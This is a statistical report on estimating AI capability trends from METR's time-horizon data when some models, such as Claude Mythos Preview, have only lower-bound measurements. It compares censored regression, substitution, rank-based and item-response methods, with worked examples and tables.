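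With all twelve models, the average month is 11.08 and the squared distances from it add up to 698.9. Mythos is 11.92 months later than the average. If m stands for the logarithm entered for Mythos, the other eleven models contribute 96.0 to the top of the fraction, and the slope is

b = (96.0 + 11.92 m) / 698.9

At 16 hours, m is 9.91, so the slope is 214.1/698.9 = 0.306 doublings a month. The doubling time is 1/0.306 = 3.26 months, or about 99 days. At the ends of METR's interval, 8.5 and 55 hours, m is 8.99 and 11.69. Without Mythos, the average month becomes 10, and the slope is 168.5/544 = 0.310.

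| Mythos entered as | Slope | Doubling time | Trend value for April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 0.291 | 105 days | about 165 hours |
| 16 hours | 0.306 | 99 days | about 225 hours |
| 55 hours | 0.337 | 90 days | about 415 hours |
| Omitted | 0.310 | 98 days | about 240 hours |

The two ends of the interval for Mythos are 2.7 doublings apart, but the doubling times they give differ by only 15 days. Leaving Mythos out has almost the same effect as entering 16 hours, because the line through the other eleven models predicts about 18 hours for April 2026. A bound just below the existing trend is weak evidence about whether the trend has changed. The forecast for April 2027 is much more sensitive to how Mythos is treated, and its highest value is 2.5 times its lowest.

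The figure for Opus 4.6 includes METR's March 2026 correction to its curve-fitting, which lowered that figure by about a sixth. The figures for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 predate the correction. Lowering them by the same proportion would lengthen each of the four doubling times by two or three days.

Other sources of uncertainty affect the doubling time at least as much as the value chosen for Mythos. Without Mythos, moving Opus 4.6 from one end of its interval to the other changes the doubling time from 107 days to 85. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that most reasonable variations in its curve-fitting would lower the 50% horizons of recent models. Lowering them would lengthen the doubling time, since those models come late in the series. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with its old task suite and 89 days with the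 new one.

Treating bounds as exact does much more harm as they accumulate. Suppose METR had kept the same suite, and two more record-setting models, released in August and December 2026, had each been measured at "at least 16 hours". Entering these two bounds and Mythos's as exactly 16 hours would raise the doubling time from 99 days to 119 days, which would look like a clear slowdown even if both new models were far better than Mythos.

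Treating a bound as exact can also lead to errors in scoring forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. If Mythos's horizon was exactly 16 hours, it was well short of her median, but if it was 55 hours, it had passed her 80th percentile more than eight months before the end of the year. METR's record is compatible with either value, so on its own it can't show whether her median was too low.

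### How common regressions handle ceilings

Many analyses of AI progress fit a large number of series with one script. In one well-documented example, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues took data from METR, Epoch AI and Stanford's AI Index, removed every row with a missing date or value, and fitted an ordinary regression to the logarithm of each quantity. They kept a fit only if it had an R² of at least 0.50, a positive doubling time, positive confidence limits, and an interval narrower than twice the doubling time. Of 298 series, 158 passed, and they chose 12 of these for publication.

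They describe no step for handling ceilings or censored values, but this probably did little harm to their published results. Their doubling time of 6.8 months for METR's 80% horizon uses data that end in November 2025, when the best models had 80% horizons of well under an hour. Private investment and patent counts have no test ceiling. One of their series tracks the smallest model that scores above 60% on MMLU, which is far below the score at which MMLU stops distinguishing between models.

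The procedure would be less safe for METR's 50% series after May 2026. The regression would treat any number in the data file for Mythos as exact, and the script would drop the model if the field were empty. Checking the four conditions wouldn't reveal the problem. The seven-model example meets all four when its last two bounds are entered as 8 hours, but it still gives a doubling time of 5.6 months instead of 4.

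## Fitting a trend that uses the bounds

Censored regression fits a straight line to the logarithms, as ordinary regression does, but uses a lower bound only as evidence that the value lies somewhere above the bound. Tobit regression, named after James Tobin, is the version with normally distributed scatter.

Searches up to December 2026 found no published censored regression of AI capability data. The published trends come from ordinary regression. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, METR fits its trend by ordinary least squares, and *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) describes METR's trend for 15 frontier models the same way. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models but fitted no trend, using release dates only for plotting. Ordinary regression was reasonable until May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview became the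 first model in the series without a point estimate.

### What each record contributes

For a model released in month x, the trend line predicts a base-2 logarithm μ = a + bx. Models scatter around the line with standard deviation σ. The likelihood measures how probable the data would be if a given line were correct. It is the product of one factor per record. As before, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point.

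| Record | Factor |
|---|---|
| Exactly y | φ((y − μ)/σ) / σ |
| At least L | Φ((μ − L)/σ) |
| At most U | Φ((U − μ)/σ) |
| Between L and U | Φ((U − μ)/σ) − Φ((L − μ)/σ) |

The best line is the one with the largest product of factors or, equivalently, the largest sum of their logarithms.

Suppose σ is 0.5 doublings. A lower bound then contributes a factor of 0.5 if the line passes exactly through it, 0.02 if the line is one doubling below it, and 0.98 if the line is one doubling above it. Raising the line further hardly increases the factor, so a lower bound counts heavily against lines below it but barely distinguishes between lines well above it.

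In the seven-model example, the true doubling time is 4 months, and entering the last two bounds as exact values gives an estimate of 5.6 months. The table shows the logarithm of each factor under the two trend lines, with σ fixed at 0.5.

| Month | Record | 4-month line | 5.6-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −0.23 | −0.59 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| 8 | 1 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| 12 | 2 | −0.23 | −0.59 |
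| 16 | 3 | −0.23 | −1.25 |
| 20 | at least 3 | −0.02 | −0.69 |
| 24 | at least 3 | −0.00 | −0.08 |
| Sum | | −1.15 | −3.74 |

The 4-month line's log-likelihood is higher by 2.59, so the data are about 13 times (e^2.59) as probable under it as under the 5.6-month line. Only 0.75 of that difference comes from the two bounds. The rest comes from the exact records, which the 5.6-month line fits poorly because the two false values of 3 pulled it down at the end.

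### Finding the best line by repeated filling in

An analyst can find the best line with software for ordinary regression, using the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The algorithm replaces each bound with the average value it would have if the current line were correct, refits the line, and repeats. For a lower bound L the replacement is

μ + σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z = (μ − L)/σ

The line with the 5.6-month doubling time is a convenient starting point. In month 20 it predicts exactly 3, so z is 0 and the replacement value is 3 + 0.5 × 0.399/0.5 = 3.40. In month 24 it predicts 3.71, and the replacement value is 3.79. Refitting with these two values gives a slope of 92.7/448 = 0.207 and a doubling time of 4.8 months.

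| Step | Month 20 | Month 24 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.6 months |
| 1 | 3.40 | 3.79 | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 3.58 | 4.23 | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 3.71 | 4.50 | 4.3 months |
| Final | 4.05 | 5.03 | 3.97 months |

The doubling time settles after about 15 steps. It ends slightly below 4 months because the bound in month 20 multiplies the likelihood of the true line by 0.977 and that of a slightly higher line by a little more.

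This differs from substituting a chosen multiple of the bound, because the replacements change with the line. They are still not measurements, and an analyst who passes the final values to an ordinary regression as if they were will get confidence intervals that are too narrow. If σ also has to be estimated, the estimate must include the remaining variance of each replaced value, σ²(1 − zr − r²) with r = φ(z)/Φ(z), or it will be too small.

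A better interval uses the likelihood and contains every slope whose best log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum, which corresponds to 95% confidence. For the seven models, with σ known to be 0.5, it runs from 3.1 to 5.5 months. Using only the five exact records gives 3.1 to 5.8 months, so adding the two bounds rules out a few slow trends and leaves the fast end unchanged.

### The METR series

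The same method works on METR's twelve record-setting models since 2024, eleven with point estimates and Mythos at 16 hours or more. The eleven point estimates have a standard deviation of 0.27 doublings around their own trend line. With σ fixed at that value, censored regression gives a doubling time of 98 days and a trend value of about 250 hours for April 2027. Omitting Mythos or entering it as exactly 16 hours gives almost the same doubling time.

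The choice of method matters more in the earlier scenario, where METR records two more bounds of 16 hours in August and December 2026. Censored regression still gives 98 days instead of 119, because the line is already far above 16 hours by August. But it would also give 98 days if progress had stopped at 17 hours, because once the line is well above a ceiling, further bounds at that ceiling can't confirm or contradict the trend.

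One way to test the method is to hide values that are already known. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) did this for runs of computer programs by imposing artificially low time limits on the training data. It compared a filling-in procedure like the one above with dropping the stopped runs and with treating the limits as exact runtimes. The equivalent for METR's eleven point estimates is to pretend that the suite had a ceiling of two or four hours. The table gives the resulting doubling times, with σ set to 0.3.

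| Pretended ceiling | Bounds treated as exact | Censored regression | Actual values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours (5 bounds) | 152 days | 81 days | 98 days |
| 4 hours (3 bounds) | 117 days | 89 days | 98 days |

Censored regression comes closer both times, though it overestimates the speed of progress. With the four-hour ceiling, its estimate rests almost entirely on the eight models up to GPT-5, whose horizons grew a little faster than those of the next three. The difference is about one and a half standard errors, so it may be chance. With the two-hour ceiling, the six exact records predict only 1.6 hours for o3, so the bound of two hours pulls the line up. Censored regression is the correct method, but in a sample this small a cruder one can come closer. Dropping the five bounds would have given 89 days, which is nearer the actual figure.

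### Adding each record's measurement error

So far σ has covered every reason for a record to lie off the line. If record i has its own known measurement error, with standard deviation s, the analyst replaces σ in that record's factor with

√(σ² + s²)

Here σ measures only real differences between models and the trend. The change gives noisy exact measurements less weight and reduces the penalty on a line that predicts a value below a bound. The interval for Mythos implies an s of roughly 0.69, so with σ at 0.5 the combined standard deviation is 0.85. A line that predicts 8 hours, one doubling below the bound, then gets a factor of 0.12 instead of 0.02.

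The softer term is right when the ceiling applies to the *measured* value, as it does for METR's estimates, but s should be zero when it applies to the true value. *Measurement errors and scaling relations in astrophysics* (2012) notes that ASURV, astronomers' standard package for censored data, handles only sharp limits, although many astronomical limits are probabilistic.

Measurement error can greatly affect a fitted slope when most records are censored, as Kelly (2007) showed in *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data*. Kelly simulated 100 objects with a true slope of 0.5, of which 71 had only upper limits, and made the measurement errors about as large as the real scatter. The usual censored fit, which ignores measurement error, gave a slope of 0.229 ± 0.077. Kelly's method gave a 95% range from about 0 to 2, which contains the true slope but is very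 wide. Much of the bias probably came from errors in the horizontal variable, which flatten a fitted line even without censoring. Release dates have almost no error, so a trend fitted against them should be less biased.

METR's published intervals are an unreliable source for s if the analyst treats the errors as independent. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 implies an s of about 0.93, but the eleven point estimates scatter around their line by only 0.27. This is probably partly because all the models attempt the same tasks. If the suite's long tasks are unusually easy for AI, the estimated horizons of the strong models will all be too high, and the scatter will stay small. Including only record-setting models also reduces the scatter. An analyst with access to the individual runs can resample the tasks, using the same sample for every model, then recompute every horizon and refit the censored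 trend. Repeating this many times gives a spread of slopes that includes the shared error.

### When the assumptions fail

The fit assumes *non-informative censoring*. A ceiling fixed before testing satisfies this assumption, but stopping a test early because the model has begun to struggle violates it. After such a stop, the true value is probably just above the bound, but the fit assumes it could be far above, so a trend with such bounds at the end will usually be too steep. METR published its notice about the 16-hour limit together with the Mythos result, so the limit was not strictly fixed in advance. But the limit reflects a shortage of long tasks, and that shortage existed before METR tested the model, so a serious violation is unlikely.

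Ordinary regression finds the right slope in large samples under many error distributions, but censored regression with normal errors does not, as Powell (1984) explains in *Least Absolute Deviations Estimation for the Censored Regression Model*. It uses the assumed normal distribution to estimate how far above its bound a censored value is likely to be, and no data from above the ceiling can check that assumption. *Modeling Variables with a Detection Limit using a Truncated Normal Distribution* (2019) simulated data from a normal distribution with one tail cut off. Under heavy censoring, Tobit regression's false-positive rate often exceeded its stated error rate. The estimated trend also depends on σ. Setting σ to 1 instead of 0.5 in the seven-model example shortens the estimated doubling time from 3.97 to 3.7 months.

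Tobit assumes constant variance. Powell also cites earlier work showing that its estimates go wrong when some records are noisier than others. METR's data have this problem because the estimates for the latest models are the least certain. Giving each record its own s accounts for the differences in noise that come from measurement.

*Independence.* All twelve models in the METR series come from two developers, six from OpenAI and six from Anthropic. Successive models from one developer share training data and methods, so the twelve records carry less information than twelve unrelated ones. A constant advantage for one developer has little effect on the slope here, because both have releases throughout the period. An advance that raises several consecutive models has a larger effect, since it can look like a change in the trend. Repeated samples from the same year cause a similar problem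 in environmental monitoring. *Trend detection with non-detects in long-term monitoring, a mixed model approach* notes that a plain Tobit fit ignores this dependence, and compares it with a statistical model that allows for it. An analyst of AI data could similarly add an effect for each developer, although two developers are too few to estimate how much developers vary.

The fit needs enough records. If the exact records lie perfectly on a line, as in the seven-model example, σ can't be estimated because the likelihood grows without limit as σ approaches zero. That is why the example needed a fixed value. Real records rarely lie perfectly on a line, but with about ten of them the estimated σ tends to be too small. The usual standard errors also rely on large samples. In one of Kelly's simulations, the actual uncertainty about the slope was skewed and had a longer tail than the standard formula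 implied.

Finally, the analyst assumes that the trend is a straight line. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable trend shapes fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Censored regression has the same problem, and the bounds do little to solve it.

### How it compares with substitution in other fields

Researchers who work with detection limits have often compared censored regression with substitution. *Epidemiologic Evaluation of Measurement Data in the Presence of Detection Limits* found in a small simulation study that entering half the detection limit can bias results unless only 5 to 10% of the values are censored. Tobit regression gave unbiased estimates. Helsel (2006) concludes in *Fabricating data* that substitution can hide real relationships or create false ones, and that scientists should rarely use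 it.

One of METR's twelve records (8%) is a bound, and adding two more bounds would raise the share to 21%. The 5 to 10% rule may be too lenient for AI data anyway, because the bounds come at the end of the series.

### Methods that need weaker assumptions

Powell's censored median regression drops the normal curve altogether. With a ceiling at L, it chooses the line that minimises

Σ | y − min(L, a + bx) |

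where a censored record enters with y = L. This works because a ceiling doesn't move the median of the records at a given date unless the median itself is above the ceiling, in which case the recorded median is L. In the seven-model example, the true line gives a sum of zero and the 5.6-month line gives 1.86. The errors need not be normal or equally large, as long as their median is zero.

A record whose predicted value lies above the ceiling adds nothing to the estimate of the slope, so Powell's method needs many records that the line places below the ceiling. *Estimating censored regression models in the presence of nonparametric multiplicative heteroskedasticity* (2000) reports that the method has failed in some applications because too few records met this kind of condition. Powell's *Two-Step Quantile Estimation for the Censored Regression Model* was an attempt to reduce the method's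 bias in small samples. Powell's method also requires a known ceiling for the exact records, including those from older task suites. It suits a dataset of a hundred or more models with uneven noise better than a frontier series of twelve.

Buckley and James (1979), in *Linear-Regression with Censored Data*, kept the filling-in procedure but replaced the normal curve with the observed distribution of the residuals, which are the records' distances from the line. They estimated this distribution with a Kaplan–Meier curve, which allows for the censored residuals. They then replaced each bound with the line's prediction plus the average of the residuals larger than that bound's own.

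The procedure starts again from the 5.6-month line, where the bound in month 20 has a residual of 0. The exact records with larger residuals have residuals of 0.14, 0.43 and 0.71, which average 0.43, so the replacement for the bound is 3.43. The replacement for month 24 is 3.90, and the new doubling time is 4.8 months. Further steps bring the doubling time to 4.0 months. If a bound lies further above the line than any exact record, there are no larger residuals to average, and the procedure treats the bound as exact. The method is therefore least useful for a model that is far above the trend.

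Miller and Halpern (1982), in *Regression with censored data*, tested four methods on 157 heart-transplant patients, 55 of whom were still alive, and judged Buckley–James one of the two most reliable. One of the weaker methods assumes that censoring follows the same pattern at every age, but younger patients were more often still alive. That method estimated that survival time rose with age, while Buckley–James estimated that it fell. Methods with this assumption are unsuitable for AI data, where censoring is even more uneven because it is almost entirely confined to the latest models.

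Heller and Simonoff (1990), in *A comparison of estimators for regression with a censored response variable*, also preferred Buckley–James, but the method may cycle between several answers instead of settling on one. According to *bj function*, Stare, Heinzl and Harrell's notes to their widely available program, this usually happens in small samples, and the program returns the average of the cycle. Currie (1996), in *A note on Buckley-James estimators for censored data*, made small changes to the patients' ages and found that the number of possible answers varied chaotically. An analyst with data on a dozen models should at least try several starting lines. Powell adds that Buckley–James does not appear to be robust to unequal noise.

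The Akritas–Theil–Sen slope uses only the order of the records, without filling in values. For a trial slope b, the analyst computes y − bx for every record and compares all pairs. A pair scores +1 if the later record is definitely higher, −1 if it is definitely lower, and 0 if a bound makes the order unknown. The estimate is the slope at which the total score crosses zero. In the seven-model example, every pair of exact records scores +1 when b is below 0.25 and −1 when it is above, so the total changes sign at 0.25 and the doubling time is 4 months. Akritas, Murphy and LaValley (1995) introduced the method in *The Theil-Sen Estimator With Doubly Censored Data and Applications to Astronomy*. R Documentation's *cenken* describes a program that finds the slope by repeatedly halving the search range.

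Astronomers have tested Akritas–Theil–Sen against an older procedure by J. H. M. M. Schmitt, which sorts the data into bins. In simulations of 100 objects, *ROSAT X-ray observations of 3CRR radio sources* found that Schmitt's slopes were consistently too low, while Akritas–Theil–Sen was unbiased when the horizontal variable had no scatter, as is true of release dates. *A Catalogue and Analysis of X-ray luminosities of Early-type galaxies* tested other methods on simulated samples of 48 to 400 objects with up to 75% censoring. It concluded that EM and Buckley–James probably give reasonable average trends and advised against Schmitt's method for scattered data like its own. The smallest of these samples is four times the size of METR's frontier series. For AI data, Akritas–Theil–Sen is a good check on a Tobit fit because one extreme horizon can't change its result much, but it can't give more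 weight to the better-measured models.

A Bayesian fit uses the same likelihood as Tobit but combines it with prior distributions for the slope and σ. It is the most practical choice when there are few records and each has its own measurement error. A prior that makes values of σ near zero very unlikely prevents the failure described above. The fit also gives a full range of plausible slopes without relying on large-sample formulas. Kelly used flat priors for the slope, the intercept and σ² so that the data would largely determine the answer.

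With few records, an informative prior can change the result substantially. In the seven-model example, the likelihood for the slope is centred near 0.252 doublings a month, with a standard error of about 0.037. Suppose an analyst expects a doubling time of around seven months and so uses a normal prior for the slope with mean 0.143 and standard deviation 0.05. Weighting the prior mean and the likelihood estimate by the inverse of their variances gives a slope of 0.213, which raises the doubling time from 4.0 months to 4.7. An analyst who uses such a prior should also publish the result from a flat prior.

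## Modelling individual task results instead of summary bounds

The bound "at least 16 hours" summarizes hundreds of passes and failures in one number. An analyst who has the individual results can fit a trend to them directly, without the bound. This is practical for METR's suite because METR publishes its raw run data and analysis code.

### What the results show about each possible horizon

Suppose a model attempts 45 unrelated tasks once each. It passes 18 of 20 one-hour tasks, 15 of 20 four-hour tasks and 3 of 5 sixteen-hour tasks. The table shows how probable these results are under METR's logistic curve at different horizons, relative to their probability at the best-fitting horizon. The middle column uses the steepness β that best fits the results at each horizon. The right-hand column treats β as known to be 0.7.

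| Candidate horizon | β unknown | β known to be 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| 8 hours | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 16 hours | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 32 hours | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 64 hours | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 256 hours | 0.69 | under 0.01 |
| 1,024 hours | 0.57 | under 0.01 |

With β unknown, the best estimate of the 50% horizon is about 24 hours. The likelihood falls steeply below 16 hours but barely falls above 32 hours. An 80% pass rate at every task length, which implies no finite 50% horizon, has a quarter of the likelihood of the best-fitting curve. The 95% likelihood interval starts at 6.4 hours and has no upper bound.

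METR's notice about its suite would turn this record into "at least 16 hours". In a trend fit, the factor for that bound depends only on how far the trend line is from 16 hours. An analyst with the individual results can replace it with

factor = average of the model's likelihood over the horizons that the trend line makes probable

where the average uses a normal distribution around the line with standard deviation σ. Take σ = 0.5 doublings and compare a line that predicts 8 hours for this model with one that predicts 16. Under the bound, the factors are 0.02 and 0.5, so the record counts against the lower line by a factor of 22. With the individual results, the factors are about 0.39 and 0.86, a ratio of only about two. The bound made the evidence look ten times stronger than it was, and no choice of cut-off would reproduce the gradual fall in the middle column.

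*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted a trend to METR's passes and failures like this, without first reducing each model's results to a time horizon. With a straight-line trend, it found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. The data ended with GPT-5.2, so no model in it was at the ceiling. The interval is somewhat too narrow because the analysis treats human task times as exact.

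### How the slope controls the upper end

The middle column stays high at long horizons because the analyst can always pair a longer horizon with a flatter curve. The analyst can't do this when β is known, so the 95% interval in the right-hand column runs from about 8 to 70 hours, although the model's results are the same.

An error in METR's fit shows how sensitive the estimates for strong models are to the slope. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software maximised the log-likelihood minus a penalty proportional to β², a standard way to prevent extreme estimates (regularisation). The penalty pulled every β towards zero, which made every curve a little too flat.

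Flattening a curve moves its 50% point away from the region where most of the data lie. Suppose the data fix a strong model's pass rate on two-hour tasks at 75%. With a slope of β = 0.65, its horizon is 2 × 3^(1/0.65), or 10.8 hours. With β = 0.6 it is 12.5 hours, so a slope 8% flatter gives a horizon 15% longer. For a weak model that passes 25% of ten-minute tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 111 seconds to 96. By flattening the curves, the penalty therefore lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened weak models' horizons, which exaggerated growth.

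Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours to 11 hours 59 minutes, even though the tasks and the model's answers hadn't changed.

METR then tried pulling each model's slope towards the average slope instead of towards zero. Predictions for tasks outside the fitting data kept improving as the pull became stronger, so METR gave all models the same β, which is the limit of an ever-stronger pull. Each model still has its own horizon, but the data from every model determine the shared slope. Models with horizons of one or two hours are especially useful for estimating the slope, because the suite has many tasks on both sides of their 50% point.

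To test the result, METR left out one task family at a time, refitted the curve and predicted the model's results on the omitted tasks. The shared slope gave the smallest errors of all the methods METR tried, on both error measures, so a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

The shared slope lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate further. METR reports this model's shared-slope horizons only after adjusting for errors in human times, but it also reports the percentage change from that adjustment. Undoing the adjustment gives horizons of about 8.4 hours at 50% success and 96 minutes at 80%. These imply a shared β of about 0.84, compared with 0.6 for the model's own curve.

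The longest tasks can't show which slope is right for Opus 4.6, because at 16 hours the model's own curve predicts 46% success and the shared-slope curve 37%, a difference of about half a success on five tasks. Shorter tasks are more informative. For half-hour tasks, the model's own curve predicts 87% and the shared-slope curve 91%. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* reports a 94% success rate on tasks between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, which favours the steeper, shared slope.

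But the same post gives a success rate of only 98% on the 82 tasks under four minutes. For ten-second tasks, which are common in that group, the model's own curve predicts 99.3% and the shared-slope curve 99.9%. Failures on very easy tasks made the model's own curve so flat. One failure where a curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood as much as ten outcomes that were each given a 50% chance. METR's logistic fit therefore lets results on these short tasks move the 50% horizon by hours. The post argues that they add almost no information about the horizon, which would be true if the horizon were measured well.

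A shared slope assumes that success falls off with task length at the same rate for every model. There is reason to expect this to be roughly true, because every model faces the same mix of tasks. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a model passes the easier ones and fails the harder ones over a wide range of lengths. But if newer models have flatter curves, perhaps because they recover better from mistakes on long tasks, the shared slope underestimates their horizons and gives them an upper limit that comes mostly from other models' results.

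### Other estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

METR re-estimated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several other ways. The values for the Weibull curve and the unadjusted shared slope come from undoing METR's adjustment, as above.

| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original fit, with the penalty | 14.5 hours |
| Corrected fit | 12.0 hours |
| Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis | about 11 hours |
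| Shared slope | about 8.4 hours |
| Corrected fit, adjusted for errors in human times | 7.6 hours |
| Shared slope, adjusted for errors in human times | 7.9 hours |
| Corrected fit, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Shared slope, private tasks only, adjusted | 5.6 hours |

To estimate the adjustment, METR simulated further random errors in the human times, observed how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to human times with no error. The result depends heavily on the extrapolation, and METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0 and 60%. After the adjustment, the corrected fit and the shared slope give almost the same estimate, though their estimates differed by 3.6 hours before it.

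The private-only estimate is 40% lower because of a handful of tasks. METR has published the instructions for about 15% of its suite, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Opus 4.6 did far better on most of these than Opus 4.5 had. On one, which involves training a small chat model, the success rate went from 0% to 100%. The drop shows how much a few long tasks can move the estimate, whatever curve the analyst chooses. It is probably not a correction for cheating, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found the scores legitimate.

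Every value in the table is at or below METR's original figure and inside the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR regards the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The upper end of the interval matters more for a lower bound than these estimates do, because they show where reasonable curves cross 50% but don't rule out a horizon of 30 hours.

Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, refitted the curves for 18 models up to GPT-5.2 with isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. In five-fold cross-validation, this reduced the average squared prediction error by 8% compared with METR's logistic curve. The estimated doubling time rose from 121 to 130 days. Individual horizons changed much more. GPT-5's fell from METR's 3.6 hours to 1.8 hours, and o1-preview's rose from 19 minutes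 to 46.

A curve with no assumed shape also can't continue past the longest tasks. If a model's success rate is still above 50% there, the method gives no horizon, because the curve never reaches 50%. This happened for Opus 4.6 in METR's simulations that added errors to the human times and used a similar method, local regression. This is useful for a record near the ceiling, because an analyst who gets no horizon knows that any finite value would come from an assumption about the curve.

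### Letting tasks of equal length differ in difficulty

Every method so far in this report has used human time as the only measure of a task's difficulty. An item response model also uses data on which AI models pass which tasks to estimate difficulty. If several weak models pass a 16-hour task, the task is probably easy for AI, and a strong model's pass on it is weak evidence that the model has a long horizon.

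A small calculation shows the effect. Measure difficulty on the scale of base-2 log minutes, so that a typical 16-hour task has a difficulty of 9.9. Suppose difficulties at that length have a standard deviation of 2, and the results of weaker models suggest a difficulty of 6 for one particular task, with a standard error of 1. Weighting the two by the inverse of their variances gives

(9.9/4 + 6/1) / (1/4 + 1/1) = 6.8

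which is the difficulty of a typical task of about 1 hour 50 minutes. METR's logistic fit would count a pass on this task as success at 16 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian analysed 26 AI models and 228 tasks in this way in October 2026. They started with METR's shared-slope curve because it had outperformed METR's standard curve on 11 of their 12 measures, then made two changes.

Their first statistical model replaces log₂ t with a flexible function f:

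ln( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, and β and f are the same for all models. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, that can only rise. In METR's version, f is a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty.

The second is a full item response model. Each task has its own difficulty θ, which replaces f in the formula:

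θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect allows related tasks to be easier or harder together, so the analysts don't need METR's rule of weighting by the square root of family size. Another term accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated runs on the same task to have the same result. The runs were all passes or all failures for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent.

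To get a horizon from this second version, Nguyen and Fithian average the success rate over all the difficulties that a task of a given length might have. Without this averaging, the result is the horizon for a task of typical difficulty instead of a random task. In the model from *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, the two horizons agree at 50% success but differ widely at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon is 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure is about 15 minutes. In the comments on the post, METR researchers agreed that the random-task definition is the right one but argued that METR's curve already approximates it because it is fitted to both easy and hard tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a Bayesian version with the same definition and obtained 80% horizons about twice METR's. One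 likely reason for the disagreement is that the post treats errors in guessed human times as real differences in difficulty.

#### Where the new fits did better

Nguyen and Fithian split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Two of their four scores measure the accuracy of the predicted success rates, and the other two test the 50% and 80% horizons directly. At 50%, for example, a horizon loses half a point for every failure on a task shorter than the horizon and every pass on a longer one. The published score averages over nearby success rates to reduce noise. Combining the four scores with three ways of weighting tasks and families gives the 12 measures.

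Both new versions beat the shared-slope curve on all 12. This is good evidence that human time and difficulty aren't related by a straight line, but the improvement is hard to confirm for any single AI model because most of the individual comparisons have intervals consistent with no improvement.

Most of the gain comes from tasks far below the suite's ceiling. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, f is nearly flat, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for AI than a two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Predictions improved most for AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the period around GPT-4. Some of these models' new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

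This affects the trend since 2024, which starts in that range. In the twelve-model series used earlier, with Mythos entered at 16 hours, raising GPT-4o's horizon from 6 to 12 minutes would lengthen the doubling time from 99 to 105 days.

A trend in ability is less affected by this problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that the rescaled abilities α from their item response model match METR's log horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own re-estimated horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast AI ability has grown, even where its conversion of ability into hours and minutes is inaccurate.

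### What remains unknown above the longest tasks

For the strongest AI models, the shared-slope curve and Nguyen and Fithian's two alternatives nearly coincide. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three fits use the same results, which include only a few long tasks and no data above 30 hours.

Their test of the 50% horizon can't detect errors beyond the longest task in the suite either. Predicted horizons of 40 and 400 hours get the same score because both are longer than every task. The measures of predicted success rates can also miss such errors, since two curves can agree on all the available tasks and diverge on longer ones.

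Item response models also have difficulty with tasks that only one AI model has passed, because the task may be easier than its length suggests or the AI model may be exceptionally strong. Results from weaker models can distinguish these explanations only if some of those models sometimes succeed at the task.

Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. Suppose an analyst extends the line and estimates a horizon of 32 hours, two doublings above 8 hours. If difficulty rises half as fast beyond 8 hours, the same ability corresponds to four doublings, or 128 hours. If it rises twice as fast, the horizon is only 16 hours. If difficulty levels off, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, the horizon would jump with almost no gain in ability.

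Comparisons between models are more reliable than the horizon estimates themselves. METR (2026) explained in January that models' results on the same tasks are correlated, so the error in the difference between two horizons is smaller than it would appear from their separate intervals. An analyst can also compare two models directly in the run data by counting the tasks that only the newer model passed and those that only the older one passed. METR still advises against drawing conclusions from a difference of 10 or 20%. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, METR researcher LawrenceC accepted that the real horizon of Opus 4.6 was already too long for the suite to measure accurately.

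### Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Adding harder tests is the direct way past a ceiling, but scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts them on a common scale using the S-shaped curve described earlier, with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. This is close to an item response model with whole benchmarks in place of single tasks.

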